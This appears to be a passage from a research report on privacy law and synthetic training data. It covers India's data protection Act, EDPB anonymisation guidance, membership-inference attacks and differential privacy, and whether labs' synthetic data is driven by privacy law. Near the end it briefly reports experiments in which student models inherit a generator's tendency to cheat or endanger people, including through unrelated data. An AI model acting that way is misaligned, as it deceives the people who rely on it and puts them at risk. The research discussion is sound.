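### What has taken effect so far

The government is introducing the law in three steps. The definitions and the provisions for setting up the Board took effect on 13 November 2025. Registration of consent managers, which are companies that let people give, review and withdraw consent to many organisations in one place, began a year later. The consent rule, people's rights, the fines for misusing data and the exemptions take effect on 13 May 2027. That date had not changed by mid-November 2026, according to *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo,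 2026).

Consent managers could eventually make real data easier to use. Rijo points out that a European consent tool acts on behalf of the website that installs it, while an Indian consent manager owes its duties to the individual. A lab could use such a service to ask many people for permission to train on their records, but the service would also make it easy for them to withdraw that permission.

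But nobody is in place to approve the applications. The government invited candidates for the Board's chair and four other seats in May 2026 and had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, according to an official cited in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The Board can't fine anyone until it has members, so the pressure on labs comes from what they expect to happen after May 2027.

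The delay may even encourage some labs to train on real data while they can. Storage counts as processing under the Act, so a lab that still holds a scraped collection in May 2027 will need consent or an exemption for it. A lab that trains on the collection and deletes it before then would have only the model left, though the model might itself contain personal data.

### Indian policy favours permission over replacement

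The EDPB first suggests that a lab planning to scrape data consider synthetic data. In its discussion of privacy-preserving training, the Indian committee instead concentrates on the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a system for sharing real records with people's permission, which India first used in finance. DEPA relies on "consent tokens", digital records of what a person has agreed to share. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* describe a version for AI training that would protect privacy when data enters the training process and make the use of personal data easier to audit. The committee admits that such technologies can lower a model's performance on some benchmarks, and that DEPA does little to control what a model does after training.

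The committee also recommends locally relevant datasets so that models represent Indian culture. A lab that replaced Indian users' questions with text generated by an American or Chinese model would work against that aim, even if it avoided every privacy problem.

The government supports research on synthetic data. In an answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, it named synthetic data generation as one of the themes of eight responsible-AI projects it had selected. Another was machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. But neither this support nor the guidelines oblige companies to use the results. The government's Press Information Bureau (2025) describes the guidelines as principles that rely on existing laws and create no new oversight bodies.

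### Where synthetic data saves the most

The table compares three kinds of text a lab might want. The Indian column shows the rules that apply from May 2027 and assumes commercial training doesn't count as research.

| Text | Indian Act | GDPR | Where synthetic data saves more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public forum post about its author | No consent needed, because the author made the information public | Usually legitimate interest; health data also needs an exception | EU |
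| A public post about somebody else | Consent of the person described, unless a law required publication | Legitimate interest is possible, but harder to justify if the details are private | India, by a wide margin |
| A company's customer chats | Each customer's consent, and a parent's for under-18s | Legitimate interest is possible, with notice and a right to object | India |

In India, synthetic data avoids the most difficulty over consent when it replaces posts about other people. A chatbot company can show its customers a consent request, but it can't easily reach people whom strangers discuss on a forum. Chats can raise the same problem, since a customer who describes her neighbour's seizures can consent to the use of her own data but not her neighbour's.

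As in Europe, a lab avoids more legal obligations by never copying a post than by copying it and then rewriting it. It would need Sunita's consent to copy the colleague's reply, even if a model then removed her name, but not to generate posts by invented colleagues. The lab has no such reason to replace marit72's own post with synthetic text. It could train on her words unchanged and have a model invent the replies.

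## Does synthetic data escape privacy law?

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so synthetic data escapes the law only if it is anonymous. Text isn't anonymous just because a model wrote it. In its draft guidelines on anonymisation, the EDPB asks whether the information relates to a person, and whether anyone could identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. If the answer to either question is no, the data is anonymous. A generator's answer to a general question about lamotrigine relates to nobody. A rewrite of marit72's post may still relate to her, in which case it is anonymous only if nobody could identify her by such means.

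The risk of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it doesn't have to be zero. The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification quicker and cheaper, so data that is anonymous today may become personal data again.

The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EDPB draws this point from *EDPS v SRB*, a case at the Court of Justice of the EU. The SRB, an EU banking authority, had argued that it didn't need to tell people who would receive their data if the recipient couldn't identify them. The Court disagreed, because the duty to inform people applied when the SRB collected the data, and the data was personal for the SRB at that point.

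Suppose a hospital removes the names from patient records and sends them to an outside company, which trains a generator on them. If the company decides for itself what to do with the records and can't identify the patients, the records may be anonymous for the company. The hospital would still have to tell its patients about the transfer. If the company works on the hospital's behalf, the EDPB judges the data from the hospital's perspective, and the GDPR applies to both. An AI lab therefore can't avoid the law by hiring a contractor to rewrite posts that the lab could trace to the people who wrote them.

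### Three criteria for anonymity

The EDPB offers three criteria for testing a dataset:

- **No Record Isolation** requires that the data contain no unique combination of attributes relating to a single person.
- **No Linkage** concerns whether someone can match a record to another record about the same person elsewhere, as the commentary *Anonymisation After SRB* puts it.
- **No Inference** requires that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion from the data.

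A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it depends on the dataset, couldn't come from general knowledge or facts about the population at large, and could affect that person's rights and interests if used. A dataset that meets all three anonymity criteria can safely be considered anonymous. One that fails a criterion may still be anonymous, but needs further analysis.

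A rewrite that keeps marit72's bus, town and drug probably fails all three. It isolates her, and a colleague could link it to her original post and would learn that she has epilepsy. The Wikipedia-style rewrite, which reports only that lamotrigine can cause double vision, should pass.

The EDPB discusses AI models and synthetic data under "No Inference". Both can represent correlations in the original data instead of the data itself, but that doesn't make them anonymous, because someone can enter what they already know about a person and get something new. If a colleague enters marit72's job and town and a student model returns the name of her drug, the answer may disclose her data or may be a guess.

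To tell these apart, the EDPB suggests producing the data twice, once from the full original dataset and once without the person's records. If a conclusion follows from both versions, it doesn't rely on that person's data, but if it follows only from the first, the data relates to that person. For a large model, this would mean an extra training run for each person, so a lab could do it only for a sample of people.

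Even learning that someone's data was in the original dataset can reveal something about them. The EDPB gives the example of a dataset about members of a rowing club, where knowing that Alex's data was included reveals that Alex is a member. If the data came from an epilepsy forum, the same knowledge would suggest that Alex has epilepsy.

Turning personal data into anonymous data is itself processing, so the lab needs a legal basis. If the source contains health data, the lab also needs an exception to the ban on processing it. If anonymisation is part of the same activity as the earlier processing and serves the same purpose, the EDPB presumes that the same legal basis covers both. A lab that anonymises posts immediately and deletes the originals also strengthens its case in the balancing test for legitimate interest. But it must tell people that it will use their personal data to produce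 anonymous data, and it can't call the result anonymous if someone can still identify them from it.

### The generator learned from people's data too

A lab can generate posts by invented bus drivers without scraping anything new, but the model that generates them was trained on human text, which may include marit72's post, so the legal question is now about that model.

Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, even if its developer never meant it to reveal information about people. That information may remain "absorbed" in its parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. The model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting personal training data directly from the parameters, or obtaining it by querying the model, is insignificant for every person whose data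 the developer used.

The developer has to support a claim of anonymity with evidence. Regulators can look at how it chose and filtered its sources, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attempts to extract its training data. A model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to others. If a regulator finds the documentation unconvincing, the developer may have broken its duty to demonstrate compliance. Barbero and Gu found that many open models readily repeat training data, so the developers of those models would probably struggle to show that they are anonymous.

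By this reasoning, a lab that downloads a generator holds personal data if the model isn't anonymous, because the lab has the model's parameters. A lab that pays for answers through an online service receives only text, though it still has to consider whether that text reveals anything about a real person.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it, temporarily restrict its processing, or make it erase the part of the dataset it processed unlawfully. Where partial erasure isn't possible, they can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model, if this is proportionate. They may consider whether retraining would fix the problem.

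If a model still contains personal data, a second company that uses it should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation. How thorough this check must be depends on the risk to the people in the data. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and a violation during training doesn't make later use unlawful, though regulators can still act against the original training.

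The EDPB wrote these rules about deploying models, and using a model to write training data for a student model presumably counts as deployment. The Opinion doesn't discuss what should happen to the student after a regulator orders its generator deleted. The student has learned from the generator's text but contains none of the generator's parameters, so a regulator would probably have to show that personal data had reached the student. That would be difficult if nobody recorded which generator wrote which text.

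### What attackers can learn from model-written text

Researchers usually measure leakage with membership inference. They give an attacker a record and ask whether it was in the original data. A common score is the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random record from the original data above a random record from outside it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested attacks by someone who could see the synthetic text but not the generator. They planted records, known as canaries, in a generator's fine-tuning data and then looked for traces of them in its output. Their best attacks reached an AUC of 0.74 on one dataset and 0.68 on another. A canary made of random characters left little trace, because a generator producing ordinary text is unlikely to reproduce it. Canaries that began like the rest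 of the data were easier to detect.

Canaries are artificial, and researchers often repeat them to make them easier to find, so a test that uses them is closer to a worst case than to an ordinary person's risk. In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) used real records instead and inserted each one once. They concentrated on records that were unusual for their dataset or had a rare label, and tried 32 ways of measuring how closely a record resembled the synthetic text. Without differential privacy, the best attacks reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83. They detected 34% to 61% of the training records while wrongly flagging fewer than 5% of the others.

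These are high rates for text that doesn't have to repeat anyone's words. But the attacker already has the complete record and learns only whether the generator trained on it. That reveals little about a public post that every large crawler has copied, but more about a hospital record or a message from a closed group.

*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* tested whether a student model trained on synthetic data can pick up private details from the original records. The researchers generated 5,000 fictional patient records and added 100 canaries, which were planted records that each named an invented drug, with up to 64 copies of each. They rewrote the records with various models, trained students on the results, and measured the probability each student assigned to the invented drug in that patient's record.

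In one example, plain rewriting kept the patient's name, date of birth, address and invented drug, while rewriting with the privacy instruction replaced all four. With GPT-5.5 as the generator, the instruction kept leakage low even for canaries with 64 copies. A tool that removed only names, addresses and similar identifiers gave little protection because it left the drug in place.

The privacy instruction worked well in this experiment, but it has no formal guarantee. An invented drug name is also easy to spot, and a generator might not detect the risk in a post like marit72's.

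Companies that sell synthetic data often use a simpler test. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, report that half of the leading vendors rely only on similarity metrics. One such metric measures the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest real training record. The data passes if a summary statistic of these distances is at least as large as the same statistic for real records that the generator never saw. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that relying only on such metrics is unlikely to satisfy the GDPR. Their paper concerns tables, but text has the same weakness, because a dataset can score well overall even when one person's data is badly exposed.

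The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if everyone in it is protected, so an attack can succeed by identifying a single person.

*Position* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) examined papers from three major machine-learning conferences and found that many gave privacy as a reason for using synthetic data without testing for it. Only a small minority of the papers using synthetic data at one 2025 conference backed their privacy claims with formal guarantees or simulated attacks. According to Zhao and colleagues, recent US legislation, such as a 2024 Utah law, increasingly treats synthetic data as non-personal if it contains no direct identifiers.

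### How differential privacy limits leakage

Differential privacy sets a limit in advance on what any attack can learn about one person. Let $D$ be a dataset that includes marit72's data and $D'$ the same dataset without it. A randomised algorithm $A$, such as the whole process of training a generator, is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

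$$P[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The inequality must also hold with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. The privacy budget is $\varepsilon$, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The term $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. This definition is close to the EDPB's test of producing the data with and without one person's records, but a proof covers everyone at once without running the process twice.

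Because the budget is an exponent, its effect grows quickly. With a budget of 1, including marit72's data can make an output at most about 2.7 times as likely, so a 1% chance could rise to 2.7%. With a budget of 8, the factor is about 2,981, so a chance of 1 in 10,000 could rise to nearly 30%.

The inequality also limits how confident an attacker can become. Ignoring $\delta$, an attacker who starts 50% sure that her data was included could become at most 73% sure with a budget of 1, but up to 99.97% sure with a budget of 8. The larger budget therefore provides a very weak formal guarantee. Researchers still use it because the inequality describes the worst case, and real attacks are usually much less successful.

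Developers often get the guarantee by limiting how much any one record can affect training and then adding random noise. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DP-RFT*, describe a method in which the generator never sees the private documents. It writes a batch of synthetic ones, and a program inside the data owner's system scores each by its similarity to the private collection. For a synthetic document $d$ and private documents $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the score is

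$$R(d) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\big(\mathrm{sim}(d, x_i),\, c\big) + z\right)$$

where $c$ is a cap and $z$ is random noise. The cap limits how much any private document can add to the sum, and the noise makes that contribution hard to detect. The generator then learns from these scores by reinforcement learning. A generator might learn to raise the similarity score without writing a sensible document, so Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o check whether each one followed its prompt. Documents that failed the check scored zero.

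Text from such a generator keeps the guarantee, whatever a lab does with it afterwards. Let $B$ be any later step that doesn't use the private data again, such as generating a billion documents and training a student on them. If $B$ involves no randomness, its result falls in a set $T$ exactly when the output of $A$ falls in the set that $B$ maps into $T$, written $B^{-1}(T)$. Therefore

$$P[B(A(D)) \in T] = P[A(D) \in B^{-1}(T)] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[B(A(D')) \in T] + \delta$$

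If $B$ is random, the inequality holds for each outcome of its random choices, and so on average. The student can't contain more information about marit72 than the generator's output did. If the lab trains on the private data again, it uses up more of the privacy budget.

But the guarantee covers only the data that the private algorithm processed. Xu and colleagues started with an existing model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, so the noise doesn't protect people whose text Qwen had already learned from. That would include marit72 if her post was in Qwen's pre-training data.

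The strength of the guarantee also depends on whether it protects a record or a person. If it covers single records and marit72 wrote ten posts, a budget of 1 per post adds up to 10 for her, which is even weaker than the budget of 8 above.

Sun and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced the best attacks on unusual records to an AUC between 0.55 and 0.65 across five privacy budgets. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the attackers detected at most about 18% of the training records, compared with 5% for guessing. A tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40% of the remaining leakage, and unusual records were still easier to detect than random ones.

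Sun and colleagues found no feature of a record that predicted its privacy risk, and the most exposed records changed from one synthetic dataset to the next. A lab therefore can't solve the problem by deleting the most unusual posts before generating synthetic data. It would have to test each dataset before releasing it.

Whether an 18% detection rate is legally insignificant depends on what the attacker already knows. If half of the candidate records were in the training data, about 78% of the records the attack flagged would be ones that were in it. If only one in a hundred was, the figure would be about 3.5%. The EDPB gives an example in which an attacker infers one employee's salary correctly but can't tell which of many guesses is right, and it doesn't count this as identification. A similar argument could protect a dataset that still leaks a little, particularly when the attacker has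 to pick from many candidates.

The EDPB doesn't say how small the budget must be. *Anonymisation After SRB* supports the EDPB's case-by-case approach but argues that a hospital or a small company would find it hard to apply. It proposes presuming that an organisation's data is anonymous if the organisation uses recognised methods, tests them and submits to an independent audit. Under the current draft, differential privacy with a small budget is probably the strongest evidence a lab can offer, but a regulator could still ask for more.

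### Does synthetic data circumvent consent?

A dataset could pass all of these tests and still seem unfair to the people whose data made it possible. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, argue that synthetic data can become a way around consent. Their main example is facial recognition in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete models trained on improperly collected data. These cases depend on showing that people didn't agree to the use of their data.

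Suppose a company trains a generator on photographs without permission, then trains its facial recognition system only on the faces it generates. None of the people in the photographs appears in the system's training data. According to Whitney and Norman, this makes violations harder to discover and punish. They also worry that synthetic data gives people less influence over models. Consent is one of the few ways people can influence a model, even if they mostly use it after the fact, by complaining, and synthetic data weakens it by separating the data from the people it describes.

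The usual reply is that learning about a population harms no particular person. The EDPB accepts part of this. The statement "Green is a popular colour" is anonymous, even if someone concludes from it that Connor likes green. In a more serious example, a bank learns from anonymised records that people with certain attributes often fail to repay their loans, and then treats a new applicant who shares them as a high risk. That conclusion is personal data about the applicant, but the records can remain anonymous because the applicant was never in them. *Anonymisation After SRB* defends this distinction because without it, almost any useful statistical dataset would count as personal data.

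The reply is convincing about what synthetic data discloses. A student that learns from thousands of posts that lamotrigine can cause double vision hasn't revealed anything about marit72. But the loan applicant may still be refused, and an insurer could use the fact about lamotrigine to charge bus drivers with epilepsy more. These people can be worse off even if nobody leaked their data. Whitney and Norman are also concerned with who decides how people's data is used, and a proof that the output is anonymous doesn't address that.

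Their argument needs some adjustment for Europe, where a lab can often rely on legitimate interest instead of consent. There, marit72 could lose the chance to object or have her data erased, because those rights don't apply to anonymous data. The EDPB's rule on anonymous models makes the concern more serious. A developer could train a generator on her post unlawfully, make the generator anonymous, and let other labs use it without the original violation affecting them. A regulator could still order the developer to delete the generator, but someone would first have to notice the violation, and the generator's output would contain little evidence of it.

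The original argument applies more directly in India, where private companies mostly need consent to use personal data. Sunita could withhold consent for the reply that named her, but she would have no similar say over the output of a generator already trained on it.

Whitney and Norman see a better case for synthetic data when the people behind the original data properly consented, or when developers build it responsibly from explicit rules without a source dataset. In the first case, a lab would have to know what data its generator was trained on and whether the people in that data had consented.

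## How much of labs' synthetic data is due to privacy law?

Privacy law probably accounts for a small share of the synthetic data used to train large language models. Most of what developers have documented is rewritten web pages, exercises and computer code, and they use it mainly because they expect it to improve their models. Privacy is a much better explanation for synthetic emails and medical conversations, because the real ones are confidential.

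### What developers put into their models

One of the fullest accounts of training data is for Soofi S, a German-English model that a consortium trained in Munich with German government funding. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists every dataset, its size and how often it was repeated. The entries for the first and longest phase of training add up to a synthetic share of about half. Rewritten and translated web pages make up 30% of the text in that phase. Exercises, worked answers and similar material add 14%, model-written code adds 5%, and German text that models translated or wrote adds about 1%.

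The US company Arcee used synthetic data on a similar scale. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), its data supplier generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a training mix of 20 trillion. About 6.5 trillion of them came from rewriting web pages, for example as questions and answers or in a more educational tone. The stated aim was to make the text more accessible and pack more information into it.

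Rewritten pages are the largest category of synthetic data in both models. Privacy law gives labs only a modest reason to choose this kind of data, because the lab has still collected the original page.

Some published figures don't separate synthetic data from human data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, reports that web data made up about 49% of the first phase of pre-training, but that includes both synthetic pages and filtered human ones.

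The leading closed labs disclose less. OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives the size of the training text as more than 10 trillion tokens and lists synthetic data among the ingredients. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 lists "synthetic data generated by other models". Neither lab says in these documents how much synthetic data it uses or why. California requires developers to disclose whether they use synthetic data, but they can choose whether to explain its purpose, according to the text of the law in ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*.

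Technical reports are also imperfect evidence of why labs use synthetic data. Engineers write them for other engineers, and a company has little to gain from announcing that its lawyers were worried about a dataset. Legal advice may have played some part even if a report mentions only data quality.

### Apple's synthetic emails

Apple does give privacy as its reason for using synthetic data. In April 2025, it described how it uses synthetic messages to improve features such as email summaries without collecting its users' emails.

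Apple first uses a language model to write a large set of messages on many topics, such as an invitation to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30. This step uses no knowledge of individual users' emails. Apple then turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device computes embeddings for a sample of its owner's recent emails and finds the synthetic message closest to them.

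The device uses differential privacy to add random noise to its report, so Apple learns which messages are most popular across all devices but not which one any particular device chose. Apple can then use the popular messages for training or testing, or change a word in them, such as "tennis" to "soccer", and run another round.

The noise still leaves a usable result. In a simplified version of the method, each device reports its true choice with probability $p$ and otherwise names one of $K$ messages at random. If a fraction $f$ of devices truly prefer a certain message, its expected share of the reports is

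$$r = pf + \frac{1-p}{K}$$

With 1,000 messages and $p = 0.5$, a message that 4% of devices prefer receives about 2.05% of the reports, and one that no device prefers receives 0.05%. With enough devices, this difference is easy to see even though any single report may be random.

Users' emails therefore influence which topics the training data covers, but the generator writes every sentence. Any habits it has, such as excessive politeness, would go into the data unchanged.

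Apple calls privacy a fundamental human right and doesn't mention a legal requirement. Privacy law may have contributed, since in Europe, a company would struggle to justify copying people's private mail for training. But Apple sells its products partly on privacy, so it might have done the same under weaker laws. Apple also uses the method for only a few features. It still trains on real text from the public web, after filtering out details such as social security and credit card numbers.

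### Medical conversations

Medical researchers often give privacy as their first reason for generating synthetic data. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, survey synthetic doctor-patient conversations, ambulance reports, nurses' handovers and similar exchanges. They call privacy the main reason for generating them, because researchers can share text that describes no real patient without obtaining consent or removing identifying details.

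Even in medicine, developers have reasons besides privacy to use synthetic data. A developer can decide how urgent a patient's message should be before the model writes it, so no doctor has to label it afterwards. Developers can also generate examples of rare emergencies instead of waiting for real ones. Some of the survey's case studies concern ambulance radio and other channels for which no labelled real data exists. Privacy restrictions contribute to that shortage, but so does the cost of expert labelling.

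It is still unclear how far this substitution can go. Most of the studies in Apartsin and Aperstein's survey tested their models on other synthetic conversations, so evidence that the models work on real ones is limited.

Banking is probably similar, because banks also hold confidential records and need examples of rare events such as fraud. The privacy explanation is plausible in both fields because real data is hard to obtain or share. But these datasets are small and specialised compared with the trillions of tokens used in pre-training.

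### Meta kept the real posts

Meta responded to European privacy law very differently. In June 2024 it paused a plan to train on European users' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to. In April 2025, the same month that Apple described its synthetic emails, Meta announced that it would go ahead, and it began training at the end of May. It used adults' public posts and comments and their questions to its chatbot, and offered a form for objecting. A court in Cologne rejected a German consumer organisation's request to stop the training.

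The law therefore delayed Meta by almost a year, but the company didn't replace the posts with synthetic ones. It argued that its models needed to learn Europeans' dialects, local knowledge and humour. That's a reasonable argument for using human text, since a model that hasn't learned a regional joke can't generate text that would train another model on it.

Privacy specialists at other companies seem to favour the same approach. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Legitimate Interests for Data in AI Training* (2025) presents the views of data protection officers from leading companies. They consider consent often unfeasible and legitimate interest often the best legal basis for training. They add that a company may need to train on its own customers' data to offer a model in some languages. Their employers benefit from this position, but it suggests that a company's first response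 to the GDPR may be to defend its use of real data.

They also report that organisations often hesitate to rely on legitimate interest because of the legal uncertainty. A hesitant company might generate synthetic data, but it might also ask for consent, use less data or drop the project. The officers mention projects that don't go ahead because companies are too cautious.

### Better scores, scarce text and cheap exercises

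Developers have good reasons to use synthetic data even without privacy law, because it can raise a model's test scores. In one of NVIDIA's experiments, a model wrote factual questions based on Wikipedia articles, and the developers added them to the last 100 billion tokens of a training run. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 40% to 50%. In another experiment, synthetic questions modelled on existing benchmarks raised the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 31% to 42%, though some of that gain may come from practice with the test's format.

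Synthetic text isn't always better. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared 10 billion tokens of real web text with the same amount of question-and-answer text that a model had written from the same documents. Average benchmark scores were 44.0% for the real text, 44.1% for the synthetic text and 43.9% for a mixture. The developers chose the real text because it scored slightly higher on knowledge and mathematics.

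A shortage of new text is another strong explanation for labs' use of synthetic data. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that a small model trained on 13.1 billion different tokens averaged 48.4% across nine benchmarks, while one trained repeatedly on only 0.4 billion tokens averaged 43.6%. New synthetic text is an obvious way to try to close that gap.

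Developers are mostly short of good text, though, not text in general. Droste and colleagues left out about 4.3 trillion tokens of medium-quality English web pages (some of which may overlap) but trained on much of the best synthetic text twice. They already had access to the human pages, so leaving them out didn't avoid any scraping. They thought the synthetic text would teach the model more.

The shortage is more severe for languages other than English. Droste and colleagues explain that they added translated and synthetic German because there is far less high-quality original text in German than in English. In the second phase of training, which focused on the best data, models had translated or written about 65% of the German text.

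NVIDIA did something similar for twelve Indian languages. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how the developers used a model to translate English web documents, then mixed the translations with natural Indian-language text. When this mixture made up 10% of the data in a further training run, it brought substantial gains. India's consent rules haven't taken effect yet, so a shortage of good text is a more likely reason for the translation than privacy law. A model trained this way gets more Hindi text, but some of that text describes an English-speaking world.

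Mathematics and code are the clearest cases where privacy has little to do with labs' choice of synthetic data. A proof or a sorting function rarely contains personal data, and generating exercises with full solutions is far cheaper than having experts write them. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a code model from the software company JetBrains, recommends synthetic code as a complement to real code, particularly for smaller models that need more varied data.

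Once such data exists, other developers can reuse it. EngGPT2, an Italian model, was trained on a dataset of exercises from NVIDIA to improve its instruction-following and reasoning. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that NVIDIA generated the exercises with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which are Chinese. Soofi S uses the same dataset. Both projects call their models "sovereign", yet both train on the output of Chinese models because an American company released it. A model can therefore pick up the tendencies of another lab's models simply because the data was convenient to use.

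NVIDIA also used Qwen3 to write step-by-step reasoning about moral situations and included it in the pre-training data for Nemotron 3 Ultra. This reasoning seems more likely than a maths exercise to pass on the values of the model that wrote it, and it has no obvious connection to privacy law.

### Copyright and blocked websites

Copyright can also make human text expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But the judge had found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use under US law, so the case encourages labs to buy books at least as much as to generate text. Droste and colleagues, for instance, licensed 193 million articles from German newspaper and trade-press archives.

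Websites have also restricted access. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets. Within a year, new restrictions on crawlers had fully closed off at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. These restrictions apply to recipes and news as much as to personal posts.

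This cause is hard to separate completely from privacy law. In Europe, the EDPB wants labs to leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping, so a publisher that blocks crawlers for commercial reasons also makes it harder for a lab to defend its use of any personal data on the site. Privacy law may also create some of the scarcity that developers give as their reason for using synthetic data, though nobody appears to have measured how much.

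### Do labs under weaker law use less synthetic data?

If privacy law were the main reason labs use synthetic data, labs under weaker privacy laws should use less of it. Soofi S and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano can be compared unusually closely, because Droste and colleagues adopted Nemotron's design for Soofi S and reported their data in the same categories. They trained Soofi S in Germany, under European data protection requirements, while NVIDIA is based in the United States, which has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) classifies the exercises in the table as synthetic data.

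| Share of training text | Soofi S (Germany) | Nemotron 3 Nano (US) |
|---|---|---|
| First phase: synthetic web text | 30.2% | 32.1% |
| First phase: exercises and worked answers | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Second phase: synthetic web text | 23.2% | 25.4% |
| Second phase: exercises and reasoning | 20.3% | 29.4% |

The German model has less synthetic data in every row of the table, which leaves out synthetic code and translations into German. Counting the translations would bring the German model's total for the second phase to about 54%, close to NVIDIA's 55%. Even so, the comparison gives no evidence that stricter law led to more synthetic data.

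The comparison is still weak evidence against an effect of privacy law. Most of Soofi S's English text comes from datasets that NVIDIA released, so the two mixes are not independent choices. The GDPR also applies to many foreign companies that serve people in Europe, including NVIDIA and the large American labs. If it affected all the labs, a comparison between countries wouldn't show the effect.

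One difference does fit the privacy explanation. A category that includes Reddit posts makes up 2.9% of Nemotron 3 Nano's first-phase text and none of Soofi S's. Droste and colleagues don't give a reason for leaving it out, and they may not have had access to NVIDIA's version. They didn't replace the posts with synthetic ones.

Economic research provides better evidence that the GDPR changes how firms use data in general. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. The European firms reduced their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to the American firms. The researchers estimate that the law had the same effect as a 20% increase in the cost of data.

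These firms made large cuts to both data and computing, whereas a switch to synthetic data would have meant collecting less data and using more computing to generate text. Demirer and colleagues conclude that data and computing are strong complements, so firms can't easily replace one with the other. Their evidence comes mostly from before language models could write useful training data, and from ordinary companies, not AI labs. The same increase in cost might lead to more substitution now that generators are good and cheap.

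### Where the effect is strong, weak or unknown

The case that privacy law leads labs to use much more synthetic data is strongest for private messages and health records, where the real text is sensitive and the companies and researchers involved give privacy as a reason. It is still uncertain how much of this is due to the law and how much to professional confidentiality or concern for a company's reputation.

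Privacy law seems to be only a weak reason for labs to replace public web text with synthetic data. Developers mostly make synthetic web text by rewriting pages they have already copied, and Meta fought to keep its users' posts. A lab might well leave out marit72's epilepsy forum for legal reasons, but it wouldn't necessarily generate text to replace it. Privacy law probably explains almost none of the synthetic data for mathematics and code.

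The effect of privacy law is hardest to judge for synthetic data that could replace users' chats. All six US developers in the Stanford analysis appeared to train on chats by default, so the law hasn't made them give up real conversations. They may still use synthetic prompts in place of chats that come from European customers or teenagers, or that involve medical questions, but their public disclosures don't show whether they do. Privacy law isn't needed to explain the use of model-written ratings, which are far cheaper than human ones.

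Synthetic data that labs use because of privacy law could matter for alignment even if it is a small share of the total by volume. Fine-tuning can work with few examples, so replacing a modest set of real questions with synthetic ones for legal reasons could influence an assistant more than billions of tokens of rewritten web pages.

Changes in the law may soon provide a better test of privacy law's effect. Labs will need consent to train on most Indian users' chats from May 2027, while Europe may relax its rules through the Digital Omnibus. If privacy law strongly affects how much conversation data is synthetic, the synthetic share should rise for Indian users and perhaps fall for European ones. Researchers could detect this only if labs reported the synthetic share for each training stage and region.

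## What does a model inherit from the model that wrote its training data?

A student model can inherit its generator's style and preferences and, in experiments, a tendency to cheat or to put people at risk. The student picks up some of this by copying the text's content and style. But a trait can also pass through data unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. Style passes easily between unrelated models, while subliminal learning is much stronger when the generator and the student started out as the same model, as they often do when a lab generates its own data.

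### What a student copies in plain view

A student model may copy the generator's opinions and refusals as well as small habits, such as advising people to consult a doctor. It may even give the generator's name as its own if the generator's answers mention that name.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a student model inherits the preferences of the model that generated its training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate student on each set of answers. The students started as base models so that they wouldn't already have learned from another model's answers. The three generators then judged the students' answers in pairs.

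Let $W_{ii}$ be the share of comparisons that student $i$ wins when its own generator is the judge, and $W_{ij}$ the share it wins when the other student's generator is. The student's contribution to the bias score is

$$\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}, \qquad A_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

and the score for a pair is the average of both contributions. A student that won 60% of comparisons with its own generator as judge and 40% with the other would contribute 20%.

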